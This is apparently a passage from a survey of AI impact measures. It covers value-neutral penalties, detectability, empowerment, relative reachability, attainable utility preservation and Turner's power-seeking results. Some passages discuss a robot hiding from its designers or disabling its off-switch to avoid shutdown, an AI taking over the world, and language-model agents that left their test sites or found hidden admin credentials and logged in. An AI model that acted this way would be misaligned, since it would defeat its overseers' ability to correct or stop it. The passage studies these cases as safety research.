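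Naiff and Goel give an example in which the size of a physical change is a misleading measure of impact. An AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Killing every human would displace very little mass by comparison. A penalty based on displaced mass could therefore give the AI a reason to kill people if that would keep the planets on course.

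Turner uses an example about stars to argue against the assumption that a change matters regardless of whether it can affect anyone. If somebody jumbled stars that no one can ever reach, the state of the world would change enormously, but he says that it wouldn't matter to us. The gravel example makes the same point on a household scale. Turner concludes that impact happens to agents and not to the world. The star example alone doesn't establish this, since a person might want distant stars left as they are, and a coarser measure that recorded only the number of stars would also show no change.

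### The bucket

The bucket of water that Krakovna mentioned comes from Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019). A robot's fastest route is through a shallow pool, and a bucket of water stands in front of the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water. The robot could save time by kicking the bucket into the pool, and Armstrong asks whether it could reverse this. If people care only about having a bucket of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If they need the exact balance of salts for an industrial process, restoring it will take a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that somebody's late husband took, the robot can't restore it.

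These counterexamples challenge the assumption that a physical description of a change is enough to determine its size. One commenter, Donald Hobson, defended the assumption by pointing to later effects. If the wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, the state of the world will soon be very different, and the robot can work this out without knowing what anyone values. This seems right for the industrial bucket but not for the widow, because losing her husband's bath water causes no large physical change. Her grief is a physical difference too, but a small one, and there is no reason for a neutral measure to give it more weight than the ripples in the pool.

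The robot could walk round every bucket. Turner thought it would lose little by doing so, and in this pool he is right. Armstrong replied that almost any action does irreversible damage by the standards of some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such damage would never do anything. The robot sometimes has to kick one of the buckets, and only human preferences determine when.

Krakovna pointed out in the comments that a penalty discourages an action without forbidding it. If there is a fire at the other end of the pool, the designer can give the penalty a low weight, and the robot will run straight through. But the lower weight applies to all three buckets, including the widow's. To tell the buckets apart, the designer would need the preference-based weights that Krakovna favours, which she thought a designer might infer from how people have already arranged their surroundings.

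An agent that uses a value-neutral impact measure will therefore sometimes protect worthless water or lose precious water. This is a serious fault in a household robot, but it matters less in a safeguard against catastrophe, which can tolerate some mistakes with buckets of water.

### Who chooses the variables

In Arbital's entry on low impact, Yudkowsky argues that the choice of variables already depends on values. Facts about the world don't determine which variables are important enough to protect, and the human answer is complicated and easy to get slightly wrong. He still hoped that "have fewer side effects" might have a simple core.

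He tested this hope on an AI whose task is to paint all cars pink. People will gasp when they see their cars. If the AI uses paint made of self-replicating machines, the machines may keep replicating and consume some bystanders. Both consequences follow from doing the task, and the designer wants to allow only the first. The obvious reason is that the first is harmless and the second is terrible, but a measure that relies on this distinction loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

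Yudkowsky looked for a neutral way to make the same distinction. Nearly every way of painting a car pink leads people to notice, and few ways lead to runaway machines, so perhaps the penalty should cover only consequences that are unusual for the task. But if the task is to shut down a nuclear power plant, we would want the AI to release as little radiation as possible, rather than aim for the amount a typical shutdown releases. He left open whether a better rule exists. As a fallback, he suggested using the measure to sort a plan's effects by size, so that human operators could judge the large ones themselves. The measure would have to catch every big effect, but without having to distinguish good effects from bad ones.

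### The bonus and the crisis

Turner went further in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, arguing that our sense of impact isn't primarily about the state of the world, however one describes it. He reasoned that if feelings of impact came directly from the details of the world's state, the mental rule that produces them would either change along with our ontology (our view of what the world is made of) or stay fixed.

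For the first possibility, Turner asks readers to pretend that they have no idea what anything is made of and then receive a \$20,000 bonus. He predicts that it would feel as big as it does now, so the rule can't depend on our theory of matter. But if the rule is fixed, an ontological crisis, or a crisis about what exists, shouldn't disturb it. For example, a person who reads physics may conclude that there are only particles and that love can't exist. Turner's own crisis about two years earlier did disturb the rule, and he vividly recalled being unsure what was a big deal until the crisis ended. He explains that someone who doubts whether anything has value doesn't know what there is to attain.

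The bonus is good evidence against an account based on atoms, but not against one based on coarse variables. A bank balance is a coarse variable, and a person who knows no physics can see that it has gone up. The crisis suggests that values contribute to the feeling of impact. But values would also contribute if people judged impact by weighting changes in the state according to their values, because doubt about the values would make the weights uncertain. The two examples count against measures that ignore values, but they don't show that state is irrelevant. Turner's own notes say that a physical difference is necessary but not sufficient for an event to feel impactful.

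In one mixed view, impact is our ability to reach different states, weighted by how much we care about them. He dismissed this as his own theory "with extra steps". Reachability is a special case of attainable utility, so the two approaches are related, but this doesn't rule out measures based on descriptions of the state.

Turner also acknowledged that nobody had offered state measures as an explanation of human feelings. Armstrong and Levinstein were designing a safeguard, which can work without resembling the feelings of the people it protects. For example, a smoke detector works by measuring particles in the air, which are not what people fear about fires.

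Attainable utility also has the problem of ontology. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments that people's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, and those things may not exist. For example, some people believe in ghosts and want them to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't preserve these people's ability to make them happy. If it instead preserves their ability to believe that the ghosts are happy, it may do so by deceiving them. Turner agreed that the formal definitions weren't yet good enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective.

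### Variables that serve many goals

The best defence of state measures is that a designer may be able to choose the variables once, for everybody. Suppose that gas fills two equal compartments at different pressures, and somebody is about to remove the partition. *The mathematics of reduced impact* observes that the average pressure is worth knowing, but knowing the two separate pressures as well doesn't help predict what will happen later. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth argues that, in general, only a few facts about any system affect things far away from it, and noise wipes out the rest. Most things in a large world are far away from each other, so most goals depend mainly on those few facts. When Filan asked whether this was connected to Turner's work, Wentworth said that the two were "pretty directly related", because averaging over many goals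 would pick out the same facts.

If he is right, a designer can choose variables by how far they carry information, without asking what anyone wants. In his comments on the bucket, Hobson proposed a similar test, based on how long a variable stays useful for prediction. The total energy of a solar system remains useful, while a string of digits computed from the position of every speck of dust becomes useless almost at once. He thought this test might remove values from the problem, though he wouldn't have been surprised if it failed. State measures may also be easier to calculate. One reader told Turner that an AI that measures its effect on people's ability to get what they want seems to need a detailed understanding of their values and concepts.

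Everyday language may already contain many suitable variables. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Turner's post, suggested that people form concepts by grouping together situations that are equally useful to them. A pile of money on the moon and a pile of money at Alpha Centauri are both "out of reach", so moving it between them has little impact. But these groupings can go out of date. American law once gave landowners everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards", which worked until there were aeroplanes. Congress then made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A powerful AI might make many concepts obsolete in the same way, and a list of variables based on them would need revising.

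Wentworth's idea also helps more with choosing which variables to include than with weighting them. Planetary orbits are among the most predictable facts we have, so they would certainly be included, and Naiff and Goel's counterexample would apply again. The idea also works best at a distance, but a household robot does most of its damage close by.

A designer who has never met the family could still list things nearly any family would want: an open storeroom, food, working water and power, and the ability to leave the house. This list would be enough to detect the robot locking the storeroom. Armstrong accepted that people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact, which is why he thought a measure needs only part of their values. The list wouldn't show whether the vase had belonged to a grandmother, so the designer would have to ask the family.

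## Information-theoretic measures and what they leave out

Someone has to write even a short list of things that nearly any family would want. Information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one thing from another, might let a designer do without a list. The designer could measure how easily an observer could later tell what the agent had done, or how many different futures a person can still bring about, which is the idea behind a measure called empowerment.

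### Could anyone tell afterwards?

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. Given only a partial description of this person, we couldn't determine from all the evidence available today whether the person had existed. Armstrong and Levinstein treat this as almost a definition of low impact, because any difference the person made can no longer be distinguished from the world's noise.

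An AI would have low impact in the same sense if a later observer could hardly tell whether it had ever been on. Naiff and Goel restate the test for a single action, comparing the world after action $a$ with the world after the noop $\varnothing$. The standard way to express how well a piece of evidence $g$ separates the two is the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{P(g \mid a, b)}{P(g \mid \varnothing, b)}$$

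where $b$ is what the observer knew beforehand. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is useless. A ratio of 10 takes an observer who started at even odds to about 91% confidence that the agent acted.

Armstrong and Levinstein take a slice of the future, such as everything there is to observe 50 years from now, and imagine feeding random samples of it to an ideal observer. Their measure is the smallest share of the data for which the expected ratio exceeds 10 in either direction, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Suppose the slice contains 1,000 independent facts. After a drastic action, each fact the observer finds is twice as likely as it would have been otherwise. Three facts give a ratio of 8 and four give 16, so the observer needs 0.4% of the data. After a slight action, each fact is only 1% more likely, and the observer needs 232 facts, or 23.2%. (In the published formula, an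 AI that is harder to detect gets a higher number, so a designer would have to invert it before using it as a penalty.)

An AI that took over the world would leave traces everywhere, so a tiny sample of the world would reveal the takeover even if no one had listed what to protect. But the forgotten Londoner may have suffered terribly without leaving any evidence that survives today. In the household example, no one will be able to tell in 50 years that the storeroom was once locked for a week, but the gravel may still be lying where the robot scattered it. Measuring impact by detectability would therefore rank the scattered gravel above the locked storeroom, as counting objects did.

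### Whose beliefs and which evidence

The ratio also depends on the observer. If a residue in the soil is 100 times as likely when the robot has acted, a chemist gets a ratio of 100 from it, while a neighbour who can't test soil gets 1. Armstrong and Levinstein choose an ideal reasoner as the observer, and the AI, whose own reasoning is limited, has to estimate what this reasoner would conclude. But an ideal reasoner with the whole slice might detect any AI, however careful, so they ask how much of the evidence the reasoner needs.

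Measuring how much evidence there is requires a way of counting it. If every atom's position is a separate fact, a random sample will contain almost nothing about newspapers or people. Sampling only written records will give a very different result. A single fact can also make the expected ratio infinite. If a line in the AI's own log would be impossible without the AI, any sample containing that line has an infinite ratio, which makes the average infinite too. The designer therefore has to decide which traces to exclude.

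A useful AI must leave at least one trace, its answer, so Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the answer from the comparison. In one of their examples, an AI picks one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners announce a success if that stock outperforms all the others. A random pick would succeed one time in 1,000. The AI has to leave the world looking like one in which its owners picked at random and got lucky. This allows a large benefit while penalising other effects, but the owners have to specify which benefit they want. The answer can still be dangerous, because the penalty doesn't cover it.

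Armstrong's earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, starts from the related idea that whether somebody built the AI should matter less than other information about the world. He admitted he had no clear way to measure how much a fact matters. The name of the next US president seems more important than the name of a plant in his garden, but the two are equally important to someone tracking every particle, since a different plant would change the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes. He suggested that the AI's inability to track everything could determine which facts count. The measure would then change whenever the AI became better at prediction.

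He thought it more promising to compare the importance of different facts. Normally, the next president's name matters more than the fact that a complicated pattern of lights and sounds could hack the human mind. If an AI is about to take over, this order reverses, because the election may never happen and the AI can exploit that weakness. A designer could penalise an AI for changing which facts matter most. This seems a good way to detect a takeover, though it still needs a scale of importance.

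For one such scale, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest taking a large set of utility functions, which score outcomes, and checking that knowing whether the AI is on barely changes the expected score on any of them. They want the set to include approximations of everything humans may care about. They also consider comparing only the shapes of the forecasts with the AI on and off, for example whether the AI makes one future unusually certain. This requires no list of things to protect, but the shape depends on how one measures the distance between possible worlds. They warn that a forecast could have an ordinary shape even if the AI had optimised the world for its own goal.

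### Empowerment

Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and its later sensor readings. Channel capacity is the most information a sender can send through a channel, such as a telephone line. Here the agent is the sender, and the world is the channel between its actions and its sensors.

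If $A$ is the agent's sequence of actions and $S'$ is the state at the end of some fixed period, called the horizon, then the empowerment of state $s$ is

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s) = \max_{p(a)} \left[ H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s) \right]$$

$H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits, so the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the end state. The maximum is over every probability distribution $p(a)$ over actions. These distributions are used only to calculate capacity, and the agent needn't choose its actions at random.

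In a deterministic world, the actions determine the end state, so the second term is zero. The first term reaches its maximum, $\log_2 N$, when all $N$ reachable end states are equally likely. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives the same two limits, zero bits if actions have no effect and $\log_2 N$ bits with perfect control over $N$ distinguishable states.

The formula contains no goals, so a designer could apparently measure the robot's impact by how much it changes the household's empowerment. (One person's empowerment can reduce another's, but here the household is a single agent.) Suppose the household has the energy for one project, each project takes a day, and the end state records only which project the household finished. The four possible projects give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Without the vase, only three projects are possible, which give $\log_2 3 \approx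 1.58$ bits.

| What the robot does | Empowerment over three days (bits) | Empowerment over a month (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Waits (the baseline) | 2 | 2 |
| Breaks the vase | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Locks the storeroom | 0 | 2 |
| Scatters the gravel | 2 | 2 |

The gravel correctly has no impact. But the locksmith takes a week to arrive, so the lock is the worst thing the robot can do when measured over three days and does no damage when measured over a month. To choose between these horizons, the designer has to know whether the family can wait a week for bread. A discount factor gives a less extreme result, since it only halved the value of each goal, but the designer also needs a basis for choosing it.

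The description of the end state matters just as much. In the table, losing either the vase or the bread means a loss of 0.42 bits. Suppose the description also records which of eight shapes the loaf has. There are then 11 end states, or 3.46 bits. Losing the vase leaves ten, a loss of 0.14 bits, but losing the bread leaves three, a loss of 1.87 bits. By this measure, the bread is now over 13 times as important as the vase, although the family doesn't care what shape the loaf is.

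Some researchers choose the description based on what the agent is supposed to want. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that an agent need not care about its whole future state, and uses a "sensor" to select the parts the agent seeks to control. This is a sensible way to build a controller, but it makes the calculation depend on values again.

A designer could instead use the senses the agent has. Such a measure ignores anything the agent can't detect. For example, *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a robot that can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so it can't perceive the effect of its pushing. A family's eyes and ears are a less arbitrary choice than a list of variables. But people can see many things they don't care about, such as the pattern of crumbs on a table, and they care about things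 they can't see, such as whether a relative abroad is well.

### A board of useless switches

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly empowerment can mislead when a description includes things nobody needs. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls work. If the robot enables a board of seven switches, the person can flip one of them or do nothing at each step. This gives $8^3 = 512$ possible histories, or 9 bits. But the switches do nothing useful, and the person cannot achieve any of the four goals.

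If the robot enables the controls for the goals instead, the person can achieve any one of the four at any of the three steps, or none. This gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the switches. An impact measure that penalised only losses of empowerment would not penalise a robot for replacing the working controls with the board.

Empowerment is more reliable as a warning that people can't achieve their goals than as evidence that they can. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that it is at least as large as goal revelation, their term for how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. The minimum goal revelation rises with the person's ability to achieve their goals. If the four goals are equally likely and no course of events satisfies two of them, someone who can always achieve whichever goal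 they have must have at least 2 bits of empowerment. Someone with 0 bits will succeed, on average, at most a quarter of the time. So when the locked storeroom reduces the household's empowerment to zero, the household has certainly lost something, but high empowerment doesn't mean that it can do what it wants.

Goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe controls for two goals that work 90% of the time and reveal 0.9 bits about which goal the person has. If somebody swaps the controls, an observer can still learn as much, but the person never gets what they want. This failure depends on the person carrying on as before, because someone who noticed the swap could press the other button. The switches are a more serious problem because no way of using them would help.

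The switches are an extreme case, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In 57.8% of them, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. Every outcome in these environments was a possible goal, so there was nothing useless to control. The two measures could agree much less often in a house full of things that nobody cares about.

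### Measuring language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, also estimated a form of empowerment for AI agents that browse websites and use software. They proposed it as a measure of general ability that doesn't require anyone to write tasks and mark the results. Their measure, "effective empowerment", is the mutual information between an agent's next action and a randomly chosen later state, given how the agent actually behaves. They don't maximise over possible behaviour, so it reflects the agent's skill as well as its situation. In one grid world, removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced it from 0.19 bits to 0.01.

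Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, converts the text an agent reads and writes into lists of numbers. It then trains a network to distinguish the observation that came later in the same run from observations in other runs. The network scores each candidate with and without the agent's action as an input, and the average difference between the two scores is the estimate. They checked the method on small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods, where they could calculate the true value directly. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94.

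They then tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four domains, models with higher empowerment also earned more reward for completing tasks quickly, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no relationship, perhaps because its tasks depended on reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. The pooled correlation across all four domains was 0.39. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, they compared three sizes of one model in two domains and found a pooled correlation of 0.71. These are few models to support a general claim, though empowerment did better than simpler measures such as how many different states an agent visited.

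The exceptions resemble the board of switches. In the retail part of τ-bench, smaller models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages, so their actions had varied effects and they had higher empowerment than the larger models. On WebArena's copy of Reddit, 40% of one model's runs left the test site for real websites, which raised its estimated empowerment while it failed its tasks. This score was misleading as evidence of skill. But a safety monitor should probably raise an alarm when an agent leaves its test environment, and a measure with no information about the task could help with that.

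Song and colleagues tested something similar by hiding the login details for a shop's administration page. GPT-4o with a short memory found them and logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, while typing invalid ones scored −0.094, a negative value that comes from the approximation. EELMA had been given no information that passwords matter. This is good evidence that a measure without goals can detect some gains in access, but not that it can rank harms to a family.

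The theoretical reason to expect empowerment to correlate with reward assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed over states. This assumption is itself a choice of goal distribution, and it gives reaching a particular error page as much weight as finding the right printer.

### Facts that carry a long way

Error pages, useless switches and the shapes of loaves all add distinctions that nobody needs. A designer might be able to use Wentworth's theory of natural abstractions to remove them without asking anyone what they want. If only a few facts about a system affect things far away from it, the designer could count two end states as different only when a distant observer could tell them apart. Switches connected to nothing and the shapes of loaves would then no longer add to the count.

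Mathematics strongly supports the part of the theory about noise. Suppose a yes-or-no message passes through a chain of people, and each person has a 10% chance of reversing it. After 20 people, the message is right 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance. No later person can recover what the chain has lost. But if 1,000 people carry the message at each stage, and everyone at the next stage starts from the majority version, the message will almost never get lost. Facts with many independent copies can therefore pass through many more stages than facts with one.

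The claim that any agent would track the same facts has weaker support. It is partly a claim about minds, and noise alone doesn't establish it, because an agent has reason to track whatever affects its goals, including nearby things that leave no trace far away. One could test the claim by checking whether AI systems with different training and goals come to rely on the same variables.

Armstrong and Levinstein saw a related difficulty in having an AI learn the concept of low impact from examples. If a particular AI is off in every example, the examples fit the ordinary concept, but they also fit "nothing happens if it is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". The second concept looks artificial, but they found no easy way to exclude such concepts. They compared the problem to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's word "grue", which in a simple version describes things that are green before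 a certain date or blue after it.

A test based only on information can't exclude "grue" (green before a certain date and blue from then on) either. Anyone who knows today's date can work out whether a thing is green from whether it is grue, and the reverse, so the two words carry the same information. But an emerald that turns blue on the chosen date stops being green and stays grue, so the amount of change depends on which word is used to describe it. This is another reason why natural abstractions don't settle how to measure changes in information, even if they show a designer which information to keep.

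The theory would therefore only partly answer Yudkowsky's objection that choosing variables already depends on values, and its answer would apply mostly to distant effects. A year from now, nobody in the next town will be able to tell whether the family still has its vase, so the vase doesn't count for an observer there. The designer can move the imaginary observer into the kitchen to make the vase count, but then irrelevant details, such as the shape of every loaf, count too.

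## The formal proposal: impact as change in what an agent can achieve

Empowerment can give the shape of a loaf more weight than the loss of a vase because it doesn't take goals into account. Turner's proposal uses many goals at once, so the designer doesn't have to know which of them the family has.

### One goal, then many

The proposal starts from attainable utility, $V_r(s)$, which assumes that the agent acts as well as possible for goal $r$. If an action leads to state $s$ and the baseline state is $s'$, the impact on an agent with that goal is

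$$\Delta_r = V_r(s) - V_r(s')$$

This is value-specific impact written as a number. When the robot breaks the vase, the number is −1 for someone who wants to display the vase and 0 for someone who wants to bake bread.

The definition makes a strong assumption, that the household will act as well as possible. Suppose the robot puts a combination lock on the storeroom. One of the household's policies is to enter the right code straight away, and the optimal value uses the best policy even if nobody could know which one it is. By this definition the lock has almost no impact, although the family can't get at the flour. The problem doesn't arise in the running example, because only the locksmith can open the door. Turner's account of feelings relies instead on what people expect to attain, and he conceded in his notes that nobody knows how to formalise those expectations.

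Power is attainable utility averaged over many goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals, and turn it into a formula:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} \; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[ V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s) \right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the goal distribution, and $\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}$ is the average over goals $R$ drawn from it. $V^*_R(s, \gamma)$ is the optimal value again, with the discount factor $\gamma$ written out. $R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$, which Turner and his co-authors subtract because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that reward.

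This leaves the reward from the next step onwards. If the agent earned 1 at every step, this would be $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ rescales this sum to 1. Power is therefore the reward per step that an agent can expect from now on, with later steps counting for less, averaged over the goals it might have.

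For a small example, let the reward in each state be an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2. If it can either stay there or move for good to a second state, it will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back each time, its power is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{2}\gamma\right)$$

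or about 0.59 when $\gamma = 0.9$. So the formula distinguishes between having an option and having it only every other day.

Turner and colleagues also prove that easily reversed actions hardly change power. If an agent can move with certainty from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most $1-\gamma$. For a patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.01.

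In the household, each goal gives a reward once and the starting state gives none, so simple averages are enough; the full formula would only multiply every figure by the same constant. The household's power is 1 if the robot waits, 0.75 if it breaks the vase, 0.5 if it locks the storeroom and 1 if it scatters the gravel. These figures depend on the goal distribution, which here weights the four goals equally.

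### Reaching states

Krakovna's relative reachability came before Turner's measure and turns out to be a special case of it. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state that the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

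A designer could simply penalise the robot for making the baseline state hard to get back to, with a penalty of $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$. Krakovna and colleagues rejected this because the penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action. Once the robot had broken one vase, it could break 99 more at no extra cost. Their alternative takes an average over every state:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\right)$$

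Each additional broken vase makes more states unreachable, so the penalty keeps growing. Taking the maximum with 0 means only losses of reachability count.

To get reachability from attainable utility, the designer assigns each state its own goal, with a reward of 1 when the agent first arrives there and 0 otherwise. The attainable utility of that goal is 1 discounted by the number of steps it takes to arrive, which is the reachability of the state. The two differ if the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.996$, a state where the agent can stay would have a value of 250 instead of 1. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, capped such values at 1 when they compared the two measures.

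Relative reachability gives every state equal weight, and this apparent neutrality brings back the gravel problem. Suppose a state records which of the four projects the household finishes and whether each of the 1,000 stones is in the yard or scattered. If the robot waits, every combination is still possible today. Breaking the vase rules out a quarter of the combinations, so the penalty is 0.25. Locking the storeroom halves the reachability of every combination, so the penalty is 0.5. Scattering one stone for good rules out half of the combinations, and scattering two rules out three quarters. Scattering all 1,000 rules out nearly all of them and gets the highest penalty of the three actions, almost 1, because the combinations differ mostly in where the stones lie.

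Krakovna and colleagues wrote a general formula that covers both measures:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x \, f\left(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\right)$$

The designer chooses the goals $x$, the weight $w_x$ of each goal, and a function $f$ that counts either losses alone or both losses and gains. Giving no weight to goals about stones removes the gravel problem, but it requires the designer to decide that stones don't matter.

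### The preservation penalty

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, turns the proposal into a safeguard. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli treat the design of a robot as a repeated game in which the designers write a reward function, watch what the robot does, correct the function and try again. A correction comes too late if the robot has already broken the equipment it needs for the right job. The robot should therefore stay able to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has specified it yet.

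AUP tries to achieve this with a list of auxiliary goals $R_1, \dots, R_N$. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal $R_i$ if the agent takes action $a$ now and afterwards acts as well as possible for that goal. The agent maximises

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $R$ is the reward for its task, $\varnothing$ is doing nothing and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The denominator is there because the unit of reward is arbitrary. Doubling every reward of every auxiliary goal would change nobody's behaviour, so it shouldn't change the penalty either.

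Krakovna and colleagues write the same penalty as an average absolute change, and in the household the two versions give the same values because each goal is worth 1 if the robot waits. Breaking the vase gives $(1+0+0+0)/4 = 0.25$, locking the storeroom gives $(0.5+0.5+0.5+0.5)/4 = 0.5$, and scattering the gravel gives 0. If the task is worth 1 and $\lambda = 0.67$, the default in Turner's first tests, the robot loses about 0.17 in reward for breaking the vase and about 0.34 for locking the storeroom. It will therefore break the vase or lock the storeroom if it has no other way to finish the task, but not to save a few seconds.

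These figures are based on what the family can attain. The published formula substitutes the robot's own attainable utilities, which works only where the two rise and fall together.

AUP also penalises gains, even though nobody minds a robot that becomes better at the right goal, because Turner and colleagues want the designers to be able to switch it off. A robot that is off can achieve nothing, so if it hides from its designers in the factory, its attainable utility is higher than if it had waited for shutdown. A penalty on losses alone would not penalise hiding. The drawback of counting gains is that a robot that mends a broken oven, making it possible to bake bread again, gets the same penalty as one that breaks the vase.

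Even when the penalty counts gains, the comparison has to look far enough ahead. Suppose a single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot stays on, with $\gamma = 0.996$. The goal is worth 250 if the robot disables the off-switch now, and 249 if it waits one step, because it could disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1. To get the full penalty of 250, the designer has to compare what the robot can attain after shutdown with what it can attain if shutdown never comes.

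The penalty differs from the change in power because it takes absolute values before averaging. Suppose the chair and the portrait are each worth 0.5, because the only good lamp stands halfway between the workbench and the easel. The robot moves the lamp to the easel, which raises the portrait to 1 and lowers the chair to 0. The household's power does not change, but the average absolute change over the four goals is 0.25. A cap on this penalty also caps the change in power over the same goals, but it forbids some actions that leave power unchanged.

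Turner's first version, from 2018, covered every goal that a computer program could express and gave shorter programs more weight. He proved that an agent in this setting can't change how well it can do at its own goal without also changing how well it could do at some other goal. The agent therefore can't improve its prospects without incurring some penalty. But the theorem guarantees a change for only one other goal, which might have a tiny weight or be missing from a practical list of 30.

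*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of the original method. The designer has to compute an optimal value for every auxiliary goal, has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given level of safety, and gets no guarantee about how often the agent will break the limit. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make an objection that bears more directly on neutrality. Whether a side effect is bad, harmless or welcome can't be judged from its size, so they argue that a designer who wants satisfactory behaviour still has to specify some notion of value. The oven is an example of this problem. A safeguard against catastrophe could tolerate such mistakes, as it could with the buckets of water.

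### What the proposal claims

Turner's series *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) moves from which events feel like a big deal to how to stop an AI from causing a catastrophe. It makes three claims that need separate support, though they are easy to read as one theory.

*Attainable Utility Theory* claims that all impact on an agent is change in its attainable utility. This truism does not support a value-neutral measure.

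Turner also claims that objective impact, the part of impact that doesn't depend on particular values, is change in power. This may be wrong, because power is an average over goals. Objective impact was supposed to be what matters to an agent almost whatever its goals are. Breaking the vase makes one goal in four unachievable and lowers the household's power by 0.25. A cheap lock that took a quarter off the value of every goal would lower power by the same amount, but only the lock would matter to the family whatever they want. A large change in power is therefore not enough to show objective impact in Turner's own sense, and the definition must also account for how evenly the change falls across goals.

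The most practically important claim is that limiting changes in an AI's power is enough to prevent catastrophe. The impact we care about, however, is the impact on us. Turner connects the two with the catastrophic convergence conjecture: goals that conflict with ours tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an AI a reason to seek power. If that is right, penalizing an AI for gaining power mostly removes the reason. But someone could accept the definition of power and reject the conjecture. The conjecture also leaves out an AI whose goal directly calls for a catastrophe, a case that Turner distinguished in a note.

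In February 2020, he gave a separate probability for each claim. He gave the conjecture 70%. Assuming it was true, he gave 85% to the claim that penalising power, in the intuitive sense, prevents catastrophe, which implies about a 60% chance that both hold. He gave 95% to his account of how people feel impacted, but only 25% to the existence of a simple formula that avoids catastrophe.

### Mean or spread

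Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, read the series in 2019 and concluded instead that an action has objective impact to the extent that it favours some values over others. On this view, objective impact depends on how much the change in attainable utility varies from goal to goal, whatever the average change is.

Hubinger doubted that impact penalties would work as a safeguard, because a penalty in the training score does little if the trained AI ends up pursuing something other than that score. He wanted to use Turner's mathematics to check whether an AI's method of pursuing goals works equally well for all the goals people might give it. Otherwise, the values that are easiest to specify will gain ground at the expense of the rest. His measure is

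$$\text{neutrality}(f, Y) = \text{stdev}\left(\{V_y(f(y)) - V_y(\text{no-op}) \mid y \in Y\}\right)$$

where $Y$ is a set of goals, $f$ is the method, and $f(y)$ is the policy that it produces for goal $y$. $V_y$ of a policy is the total discounted reward that one can expect from it, and the no-op policy does nothing. The standard deviation is 0 if the method helps every goal equally, so a higher number means less neutrality.

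Hubinger's first version ignored the sign of each change until Turner pointed out the mistake. Without the signs, a method that adds 0.5 to half of the goals and subtracts 0.5 from the other half would appear perfectly neutral.

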